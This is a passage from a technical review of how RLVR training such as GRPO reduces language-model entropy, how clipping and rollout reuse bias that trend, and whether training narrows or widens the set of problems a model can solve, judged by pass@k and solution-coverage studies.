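| The one at 0.2 | 0.52, 0.40, 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| The one at 0.1 | 0.60, 0.17, 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The dividing line $e^{-0.80}$ is 0.45, so only the action with probability 0.7 lies above it. The correct action becomes more probable in all three cases, but entropy falls only when that action was already the most probable.

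The overall trend in entropy depends on how often each case occurs. If the policy is perfectly calibrated, an action with probability 0.7 is correct 70% of the time, and the average update lowers entropy by 0.19. If its confidence were uninformative and each action were correct a third of the time, the three changes that the formula predicts would cancel out. The exact changes would still lower entropy by 0.02 on average, which is a second-order effect. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related finding that sampling noise alone can lower entropy over many updates.

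Cui and colleagues tested the plain version of the formula on Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it with GRPO, using fresh rollouts for every update, and treated each complete response as one action. The covariance started large, then settled at a lower level but stayed positive. Its curve closely resembled that of the entropy lost at each step. The covariance was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, where the model's high-probability responses are less reliably correct.

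A small number of tokens account for much of this covariance. At the first training step, it averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Cui and colleagues therefore propose two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that restrain only a tiny fraction of tokens.

### Which tokens raise entropy and which lower it

The covariance describes the average trend in entropy much better than the changes at individual tokens. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared token-level covariance with the change in entropy at the same positions in three Qwen models and found a correlation between 0 and 0.05. They attribute this to how Cui and colleagues compute covariance for single tokens. The method compares each token with an average over the whole batch, as if entropy were the same everywhere. But a token with probability 0.3 is relatively likely where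 the entropy is 2 nats, because the line between likely and unlikely tokens is then 0.14, and relatively unlikely where the entropy is 0.8 nats.

Hao and colleagues' own estimator uses the entropy at the token's position, and its correlation with the actual change was about 0.4. This is still far from exact, but it supports a simple classification:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
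| Positive advantage (correct response) | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage (incorrect response) | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

They tested the classification by intervening on 10% of the tokens in one cell at a time. They doubled the weight of those tokens in the update if the cell was one where entropy should rise, and left them out if it was one where entropy should fall. All four interventions kept entropy higher than ordinary GRPO did.

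### The link between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues also measured how entropy and accuracy change together. They trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems, without an entropy bonus or a penalty for drifting from a reference model. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the shares were 94% and 93%.

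In each run, a curve with two fitted coefficients described the relationship:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on test problems and $H$ is token entropy. At zero entropy, accuracy is $b-a$, which Cui and colleagues interpret as the ceiling for that model and training set. On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO and two other algorithms followed the same curve, which suggests that the coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend more on the model and data than on how the algorithm computes advantages. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both coefficients changed smoothly with model size.

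They then fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding, and the error for the final step was 0.5 and 1.9. These errors are small, but the early fit alone predicts only the accuracy ceiling. The formula calculates accuracy from entropy, so predicting accuracy at a particular later step also requires the entropy at that step.

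A good fit does not show that the loss of entropy limits accuracy. In these runs both quantities change quickly and then level off, so a flexible curve could fit the relationship between them even if neither caused the other. The exponential form also matters little, because for entropies below 0.3, $e^H$ is within 4% of $1+H$ and the curve is nearly a straight line.

Huang and colleagues offer a partial explanation in which rising accuracy lowers entropy, rather than the reverse. They split whole-response entropy into three parts:

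$$H=h(\rho)+\rho\,H^{+}+(1-\rho)\,H^{-}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of correct responses, and $H^{+}$ and $H^{-}$ are the entropies among correct and incorrect responses. The term $h(\rho)$, the uncertainty about whether a response will be correct, is at most 0.69 nats. In their experiments, incorrect responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose $H^{+}$ is 40 nats and $H^{-}$ is 120. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60% and nothing else changes, whole-response entropy falls from about 104 to 73 nats, although the correct responses are as varied as before.

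This effect would make accuracy vary roughly linearly with entropy without any harm to exploration. Huang and colleagues do not think it is the whole explanation, because it cannot account for the losses of diversity and pass@k reported in other studies. The decomposition also applies to whole responses, so it carries over to token entropy only if response lengths stay fairly steady.

Experiments that control entropy test the law more directly. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used an entropy bonus that switches on only when entropy falls below its starting level of 0.37. After an early dip, entropy returned to around that level, yet accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and ended at 34.0%. Ordinary GRPO ended at 31.4%, with entropy down to 0.02. The difference is small for a test with 30 questions, but under the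 law a policy that kept its entropy should hardly have improved.

Cui and colleagues also limit their claim. They do not consider the law universal, and they note that studies with other starting models or off-policy training data found different entropy patterns. When they controlled entropy themselves, they found no clear relationship between its level and performance. The law is therefore best understood as describing training without intervention on entropy.

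### How clipping adds a bias

Clipping restricts rare tokens much more than likely ones. With the usual cap of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 in a correct response can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears. A token at 0.9 would reach the cap at 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so the cap doesn't limit its rise. The cap resets with each batch of rollouts, but a token that reached it every time would still need 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5.

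The probabilities of likely tokens also change less in relative terms. Raising a token's logit by 0.3 increases a probability of 0.01 by more than a third, but a probability of 0.9 by less than 3%. Hao and colleagues counted the clipped tokens in the first ten steps of a GRPO run and found that most had low probabilities.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) proved in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that, under simplifying assumptions, the upper and lower clips have opposite effects on entropy. The upper clip lowers entropy because it stops the probability of rare tokens in correct responses from rising further, which would have increased entropy. The lower clip keeps entropy higher because it stops the probability of rare tokens in incorrect responses from falling further.

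The proof requires a single token to have almost all of the probability at each position. This is common in language models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. A model with random initial weights spreads its probability almost evenly, and Park and colleagues found that clipping did not bias its entropy in either direction.

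They also checked the result with a real optimiser, giving copies of Qwen2.5-3B an identical first update and changing only the clipping in the second. The lower clip raised entropy by about 0.0006 nats and the upper clip lowered it by about 0.0015. With equal caps, clipping therefore lowered entropy by a net 0.0009 nats or so in a single update. If that loss stayed constant, it would total more than 0.2 nats over 250 updates, a large part of the entropy these models typically start with.

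Jin and colleagues varied the caps over complete training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along with the number of updates for each batch of rollouts. Average accuracy and pass@64 in the table refer to five mathematics benchmarks:

| Setting | Entropy after training | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both caps 0.2, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Both caps 0.2, two updates | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
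| Both caps 0.2, four updates | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper cap raised to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower cap raised to 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Lower cap reduced to 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Raising the upper cap, a method known as clip-higher, left entropy 30 times as high as in the default run with four updates. Relaxing the lower cap by the same amount reduced entropy slightly, and tightening it raised entropy, as the theory predicts. Without any clipping, entropy was nearly four times as high as in the default run but still far below the starting value of 0.37. Clipping therefore speeds up the collapse but is not its only cause. Park and colleagues also found that entropy fell with real rewards even after they removed the upper clip.

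In Park and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the upper clip raised average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy barely changed (38.0% and 38.2%). Removing the lower clip instead reduced pass@32 to 50.2%. The averages varied by about 3 to 5 points across three repeated runs, so the benefit of removing the upper clip is clearer than the harm from removing the lower one.

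### Reused rollouts and narrow training data

On the first update after sampling, the policy is still the one that generated the rollouts, so no token's probability has changed enough to be clipped. The bias from clipping can build up only if developers reuse the same batch for further updates. Jin and colleagues found that this reuse amplifies the existing trend in entropy. More updates per batch made entropy fall faster when both clipping caps were 0.2 and rise faster when the upper cap was 0.28.

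Reuse also improved the reward on training problems much more than test results. Going from one update to four raised average test accuracy by less than one percentage point and lowered pass@64 by three points. Jin and colleagues suspect overfitting.

However, using each batch only once does not reliably prevent collapse. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared eight updates per batch with one, again on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy began at about 0.25 in both runs, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero. It fell faster than in Jin and colleagues' single-update run, where it ended at 0.118. A likely reason is that Xu and colleagues gave their single-update runs a learning rate 2.8 times as high, to compensate for the larger batch behind each update.

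Less varied training data also lowers entropy. Jin and colleagues built smaller training sets from a collection of about 17,000 problems, choosing either at random or from clusters of similar problems. Entropy tended to be lower with smaller sets, and at every size except one it was lower with clustered problems than with random ones. Yet a model trained on only 616 clustered problems was about as accurate as one trained on the full collection, despite the additional loss of entropy.

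### Adding up the gains and losses

Xu and colleagues explain the collapse by estimating each token's contribution and adding up the increases and decreases in entropy separately. They call this the entropy flow. For rollouts from the current policy, their estimate at position $t$ is

$$\Delta H_t\approx-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A_t\,(1-\pi_a)^2\,(\log \pi_a+H_t)\right]$$

The factor $(1-\pi_a)^2$ gives little weight to tokens that were already almost certain. Xu and colleagues adapted the formula from Hao and colleagues, who use a different weight that is also never negative. In both versions, whether training on a token raises or lowers entropy depends only on the sign of its advantage and on whether its probability is above or below $e^{-H_t}$.

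During the first 50 steps of GRPO, the decreases in entropy were much larger than the increases. The net change then approached zero, but by then little entropy remained. Xu and colleagues also calculated how the updates blocked by clipping would have changed entropy in a run with the higher upper limit. Tokens clipped at the upper limit would mostly have increased entropy and those clipped at the lower limit would mostly have reduced it, which agrees with Park and colleagues' theory.

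Their remedy, On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), rescales the two groups of tokens until their estimated effects cancel. If the increases in a batch add up to $I$ and the decreases to $D$, the algorithm computes

$$\lambda=\frac{D-I}{D+I}$$

OPEFO multiplies the updates that increase entropy by $1+\lambda$ and those that reduce it by $1-\lambda$. For example, if the reductions total $D=3$ and the increases total $I=1$, then $\lambda$ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. OPEFO changes the size of each token's contribution but never its sign, and it adds no separate entropy term that could compete with the reward.

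Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, ordinary GRPO scored 45.5%, GRPO with a single update per batch scored 50.1%, and OPEFO scored 52.4%. Two thirds of the total gain therefore came from using each batch only once (with the higher learning rate), even though entropy collapsed just as quickly in that run as in ordinary GRPO. Keeping entropy stable added the remaining 2.3 percentage points.

The imbalance that OPEFO corrects is also very small for most of the run. The average $\lambda$ over training was about 0.001, which means that decreases exceeded increases by roughly 0.2%. Xu and colleagues report that fixing $\lambda$ at 0.001 gives 49.8%, and they present this as an improvement over single-update GRPO. But the 45.5% they list for that baseline is ordinary GRPO's score in their main results. Single-update GRPO scored 50.1%, so the fixed value brings no gain, and any benefit must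 come from adjusting $\lambda$ batch by batch. Their estimates also rest on the same first-order, tabular assumptions as the covariance formula, and they tested the method only on mathematics.

### The role of correct responses

A policy samples likely tokens most often, so positive advantages mostly make it more certain and negative advantages mostly make it less certain. Because GRPO's advantages add up to zero, the two effects would roughly cancel if correct and incorrect responses had the same length and consisted of equally likely tokens. Entropy falls because the tokens in correct responses tend to be more likely than those in incorrect ones.

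Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. They tested this by removing either the negative or the positive advantages from training. Without negative advantages, entropy ended at 0.015, lower than with ordinary GRPO. Without positive advantages, it ended at 0.88, more than twice its starting value. Both runs had lower average accuracy than ordinary GRPO (42.3% and 42.7%, against 45.0%), so dropping the correct responses is not a good remedy.

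The same study found that models become overconfident as entropy collapses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually gave its correct responses a higher average log-probability per token than its incorrect ones. GRPO raised the probability of both kinds of response and narrowed the gap between them, so the model's confidence predicted less reliably whether an answer was right. A negative entropy bonus, which speeds up the collapse, increased the overconfidence, and a positive bonus reduced it.

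The narrowing gap may also help explain why the collapse slows down. The covariance depends on how strongly the policy's confidence predicts success, and a smaller gap means each update has less of this relationship to reinforce. Cui and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, since the covariance fell during training but remained positive. However, entropy was also approaching zero, which limited how much further it could fall.

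Jin and colleagues' remedy, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, multiplies the loss on positive-advantage tokens by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. This is a different quantity from the $\lambda$ in OPEFO. They tried three ways of setting it:

- In the stage-based version, the weight is 0 for the first half of training and then rises steadily to 1.
- In the epoch-wise version, it rises from 0 to 1 over successive passes through the data.
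- In the entropy-guided version, it starts at 0, drops by 0.05 whenever entropy is below a target of 0.2 and otherwise rises by 0.05.

The entropy-guided version kept entropy close to its target and had the best average accuracy of the three. It reached 45.7% average accuracy and 73.2% pass@64, compared with 45.0% and 71.3% for ordinary GRPO. A cruder method, which ignores a small random subset of positive-advantage tokens, reached 44.9% and 73.1%. Picking out particular tokens may therefore matter less than weakening the update from positive-advantage tokens.

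The improvement did not extend to coding, which was not in the training data. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the base model solved 3.6% and the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 12.4%. The entropy-guided model solved 6.9%, although its entropy was ten times that of the ordinary GRPO model.

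## Whether training narrows the range of problems a model can solve

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves one with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
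|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The trained model is better with up to three attempts, and the original is better with four or more. If training had lowered the second probability to 0.001 instead of 0, the trained model's average pass@100 would be 0.55, but its pass@10,000 would be almost 1. A low score at one value of k therefore doesn't show whether the model can no longer produce a solution or just produces it rarely.

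*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts every problem that a model would solve at least once with unlimited samples, which avoids having to choose a k. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. With unlimited samples, any model would therefore eventually write any solution. In practice, a "solvable" problem is one that the model solves within a stated number of attempts.

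### Why training misses rare solutions

GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts if none of them is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p=0.001$, 98.4% of groups of 16 will contain no correct answer ($0.999^{16}$). On average, the problem would have to come up 63 times to produce one group with a correct answer. That answer would get a large advantage of +3.87, but each problem may come up only a few times in a training run.

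Even at $p=0.02$, 72% of groups contain no success. If updates from other problems teach the model to start every problem the same way, its success rate on a problem that needs a different start can drop from 0.02 to nearly 0 without that problem contributing to any update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems just beyond a model's reach, which would extend its range most, are the least likely to give a signal.

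Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that this cost depends on the base model. They define a coverage coefficient, which compares the best policy $\pi^*$ with the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the best policy would write a certain proof half the time and the base model writes it once in a million attempts, the coefficient is at least 500,000. Up to constants, the number of responses that any algorithm in their framework must sample is at least

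$$T_{\text{comp}}\gtrsim\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for drifting from the base model. A strong penalty keeps the best policy close to the base model, which limits how much training can narrow the range of problems the model can solve.

An algorithm that deliberately seeks informative responses can use few reward labels even when coverage is poor, because the number it needs doesn't depend on coverage. This helps when each label requires a human expert or a slow experiment. In RLVR, the checker is usually a program that needs little compute. Most of the compute goes to generating responses, which is the step the lower bound applies to.

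The theorem covers linear softmax policies, which correspond roughly to training only a model's last layer. Foster and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, exploring step by step depends on the base model's coverage of single tokens rather than whole responses. If a solution needs ten choices that the base model makes with probability 0.1 each, the model produces the whole sequence with probability $10^{-10}$, but each choice is easy to find separately.

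### Problems solved before and after training

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and visual problems, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with few samples, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points with 128 samples per problem.

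They also followed a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 training problems and 821 test problems from the same collection:

| Training step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

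Test accuracy rose mostly in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell mostly after that. At 128 prompts per step, 450 steps is about 29 passes through the training problems, so repetition may account for part of the drop in pass@256. Not every algorithm narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. PPO and two others reached a test pass@256 of 69.2% to 69.7%, slightly above the base model, with accuracy similar to GRPO's at step 150.

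On the 2024 AIME, a trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved the same 19 and four more. Lower entropy explains only part of such losses. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed lower than the base model's. But a 7B model that learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested.

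Wu and colleagues counted gains and losses problem by problem, with up to 8,192 samples in mathematics and 16,384 on some logic puzzles. The table covers all the problems in their comparison, except that for OLMo-2 it covers only mathematics, with 256 samples.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
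| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 (1B) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

If training had changed nothing, random sampling would still produce some gains and losses, but the two counts should be about equal. For ProRL, losses were more than three times as common as gains, although the model still solved 93% of the problems its base model had solved.

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is an important test because its developers designed it to keep exploration going. It combines long GRPO training with a higher upper clipping limit, a penalty for drifting from a reference model and periodic resets of that reference model. The developers argued that training can substantially expand the range of problems a model can solve in domains where the base model is weak. Four of them also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*.

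The results on some tasks support them. ProRL kept its lead over the base model at the largest number of attempts on three types of puzzle, including one version of graph colouring. On another version, it solved 96% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%.

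Wu and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one to imitate written solutions and the other by reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, DAPO had the higher pass@1 (41% against 36%), but imitation had the higher pass@256 (67% against 55%). The base model's pass@256 was 63%, so training on this dataset could widen the range of problems the model solved, but DAPO narrowed it.

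### Solutions that trained models stop using

A model can also lose some of its ways of solving a problem while still being able to solve it. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) studied this with Countdown, where a program can list every valid equation for a puzzle. They sampled 320 responses per puzzle and measured solution coverage, the share of the valid equations that appeared at least once. The two training runs used PPO on Qwen2.5-3B and GRPO on its instruction-tuned version.

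| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Coverage fell by 67% in the PPO run and 43% in the GRPO run. The 67% is measured from step 50, because fewer than 3% of the base model's responses followed the required format. Compared with the base model, the final PPO model had slightly higher coverage and a much higher pass@256. Training therefore first widened the range, probably in large part by teaching the format, and then narrowed it. (Zhou and Li describe pass@1 as rising more than fiftyfold from step 50 to step 275, but their own figures show a rise of less than sixfold.)

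Of the puzzles the model solved at step 50, 33 had no correct answer at step 275, even with 2,048 samples each. The narrowing also affected the 58 puzzles it solved at both steps, where coverage fell from 56% to 29%.

To find where in a response the change happened, Zhou and Li took 1,530 correct solutions written by their solver and compared each token's probability early and late in the PPO run. Up to the first arithmetic operation, the average log-probability per token fell by 4.50 nats, which makes each token about 90 times less likely on average. In the rest of the solution it fell by only 0.28 nats, a factor of about 1.3. In the GRPO run, the corresponding drops were 8.08 and 0.71 nats.

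They then supplied openings that the model seldom produced, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let it continue. At step 275, supplying the opening raised the share of responses that used it and reached a valid solution from 1.8% to 21.2%. Part of this increase is automatic, since a model given an opening no longer has to produce it. But the share that reached any valid solution also rose, from 6.0% to 26.1%, close to the model's ordinary accuracy of 28.5%.

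The clearest evidence comes from 28 openings that the model used at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these openings, the step-275 model completed 53% of its attempts correctly, compared with 48% for the step-50 model. The difference is within the margin of error, but the later model could clearly still finish these solutions.

Countdown leaves only six to ten tokens of calculation after the opening, so it may understate how often models fail later in a solution. On longer problems, Zhou and Li gave trained models first calculations that only the base model had produced. The trained models reached a correct answer in 85% of attempts on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and 71% on the harder MATH500.

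Other tasks with several correct answers show similar losses. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, calculated the chance that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, that chance fell in 14 of 15 combinations of task and training method. In one case, the number of Python problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22 out of 128.

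One proposed explanation for the loss of variety is the same lock-in that affects a softmax bandit. All correct solutions earn the same reward, but training reinforces the common ones more often. The recent OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol also showed little variety, averaging 1.16 different graph colourings in eight correct responses. Without a comparison from before its training, this doesn't show that RLVR was responsible.

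In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue that the loss of strategies eventually destroys accuracy. They define a strategy as a group of responses whose probabilities rise and fall together under training, and prove that, under certain conditions, GRPO and two related methods concentrate nearly all probability on one strategy per problem. Accuracy dropped abruptly late in training with all five standard recipes they tested. The theorem makes strategy loss a plausible cause, but numerical instability could also produce an abrupt drop.

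A model can lose strategies during training and still solve as many problems. Zhou and Li tested a 7B model on six mathematics benchmarks before and after RLVR. The entropy of the model's first calculation fell by 30%, but pass@64 stayed almost the same (75.4% before and 76.0% after). A problem counts as solved if one strategy works, so the model stops solving it only when it loses every strategy that works.

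### Evidence that training adds solutions

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a fall in average pass@256 can hide new abilities. For a problem with success rate $p$, a small increase in $p$ changes pass@k at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the derivative of pass@k with respect to $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With $k=256$, this is about 198 at $p=0.001$ and almost zero at $p=1/8$. Further training on a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts therefore cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the policy. For this reason, some researchers train directly for pass@k.

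Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolved.

When Chen and colleagues trained only on groups of responses without a correct answer, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from these groups, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score and every response has the same score. Chen and colleagues score wrong answers −1 rather than 0, so if the method doesn't subtract the average, each failure makes the sampled response less likely and leaves more probability for alternatives.

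However, a model may solve a problem for the first time by luck. A problem with a success rate of 0.002 has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256, even without training in between. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of this selection effect. One system's accuracy was 9.4% on eight problems picked because it had solved each at least once in 16 attempts, but fell to 3.6% with 256 attempts per problem.

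In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) controls for this by subtracting the number of problems that only the starting model solves from the number that only the trained model solves. The study covers 20 released models, including ProRL v2, and counts a problem as unsolved if a model finishes eight responses and gets all of them wrong. On this measure, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five (3.5%) held up when Yang resampled them or read the solutions.

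Yang also found that token budgets distort these comparisons. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in accuracy came from how often the model finished its answer within the limit. On problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they reached 68% accuracy, compared with 44% for the starting models. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80% on the same problems. The starting model could already solve many of the problems that training seemed to have made solvable, but it needed more tokens to finish.

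Outside help can extend the range more clearly. Cai and colleagues gave five models a few teacher-written solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, then continued with GRPO, and repeated this over three rounds. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. The models solved 226 of the 538 problems they had failed before training. Some of this gain may again come from models finishing their answers in time, since one starting model, already trained for long reasoning, solved only 16.7% of the 2024 AIME problems in 256 attempts. Because the models were given a teacher's solutions, the gain also doesn't show what they can discover through reinforcement learning alone.

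Better evidence of discovery comes from small tasks where researchers control what the model has practised. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), the experimenters removed from the training data all Countdown puzzles with solutions of the form A/B + C, and longer puzzles built on that form. A 1.5B model still learned to use the form. The base model could write such equations but very rarely used them on the right puzzle, even with 512 times as many samples as in training.

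*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that this kind of gain depends on the model first learning the component skills separately. When it had, reinforcement learning taught it to combine them, and it stayed ahead of the model without reinforcement learning up to 512 attempts. When earlier training had taught only the combined task, the model without reinforcement learning caught up by 32 attempts. RLVR can therefore produce combinations that were extremely rare before, but these experiments don't show how often that happens in ordinary mathematical training.

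### Correct reasoning or lucky answers

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts and nearly all within 8,192. Even if only one response in 20 ended in a random guess, guesses alone would solve about a third of the problems within 8,192 attempts. *The Invisible Leash?* reports scores of 93.3% for the base model and 83.3% for ProRL at that sample size, so these scores are weak evidence about reasoning.

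Guessing would also favour the base model. Its wrong answers are more varied, so over many attempts it is more likely to reach the correct answer by chance. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's final answers had about half the entropy of its base model's (0.66 against 1.30).

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 such problems had at least one solution with correct reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On the AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were five of six and four of six. These checks show that the base model's rare successes often come from correct reasoning, but the AIME samples are too small for a reliable comparison of the two models.

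*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) instead uses a language model to grade the reasoning and counts a response only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It found that Qwen2.5-32B often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, which inflated its ordinary pass@k. After DAPO training, the same model kept high scores even when several gradings all had to accept the reasoning. This weakens the case that training narrows the range of mathematics problems a model can solve. However, the grader can also make mistakes, and more attempts give it more chances to accept a bad solution.

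Lucky answers cannot explain all of the narrowing. A program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance, yet Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in coding. In Countdown, the answer is the equation itself, so a correct answer cannot contain faulty arithmetic, yet the range of problems solved still shrank after growing at first. But even a reliable pass@k measures only how often a model succeeds. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) caution in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that a gain at large k doesn't prove that the model has found a strategy its base model lacked.

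## What entropy reveals about exploration

A policy with zero token entropy writes the same response to a problem every time, so it cannot explore across attempts. Above zero, policies with the same entropy can explore very different amounts. Researchers still often treat high entropy as exploration and low entropy as exploitation, because entropy takes little extra compute to measure with each batch of rollouts, whereas measuring pass@k at a large k takes hundreds of samples per problem.

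### Wordings, methods and mistakes

Suppose two policies write correct solutions of 500 tokens. The first is equally likely to use either of two methods, which it selects at one position, and everything else is fixed. Its whole-response entropy is 0.69 nats, so its token entropy is 0.0014. The second always uses the same method but is equally likely to use either of two synonyms at each of 100 positions. Its whole-response entropy is 69 nats, and its token entropy is 0.14. The second policy's token entropy is 100 times as high, although it uses only one method.

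*Not All Entropy Is Equal* separates the two kinds of variety with the chain rule for entropy:

$$H(Y\mid \text{correct})=H(Z\mid \text{correct})+\mathbb{E}_{Z}\bigl[H(Y\mid Z,\text{correct})\bigr]$$

Here $Y$ is the response and $Z$ is the method it uses, and "correct" requires valid reasoning as well as the right answer. The first term measures variety between methods, and the second measures variety within a method. Every free choice of words adds to the second term, so it can easily be much larger than the first. If entropy falls during training, the policy may have dropped a method or merely settled on one way of phrasing a method.

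A policy can still produce many different wordings after its entropy collapses. Jin and colleagues' GRPO run ended with a token entropy of about 0.02 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, that adds up to 20 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about 485 million texts. The entropy would be the same whether those texts used one method or ten.

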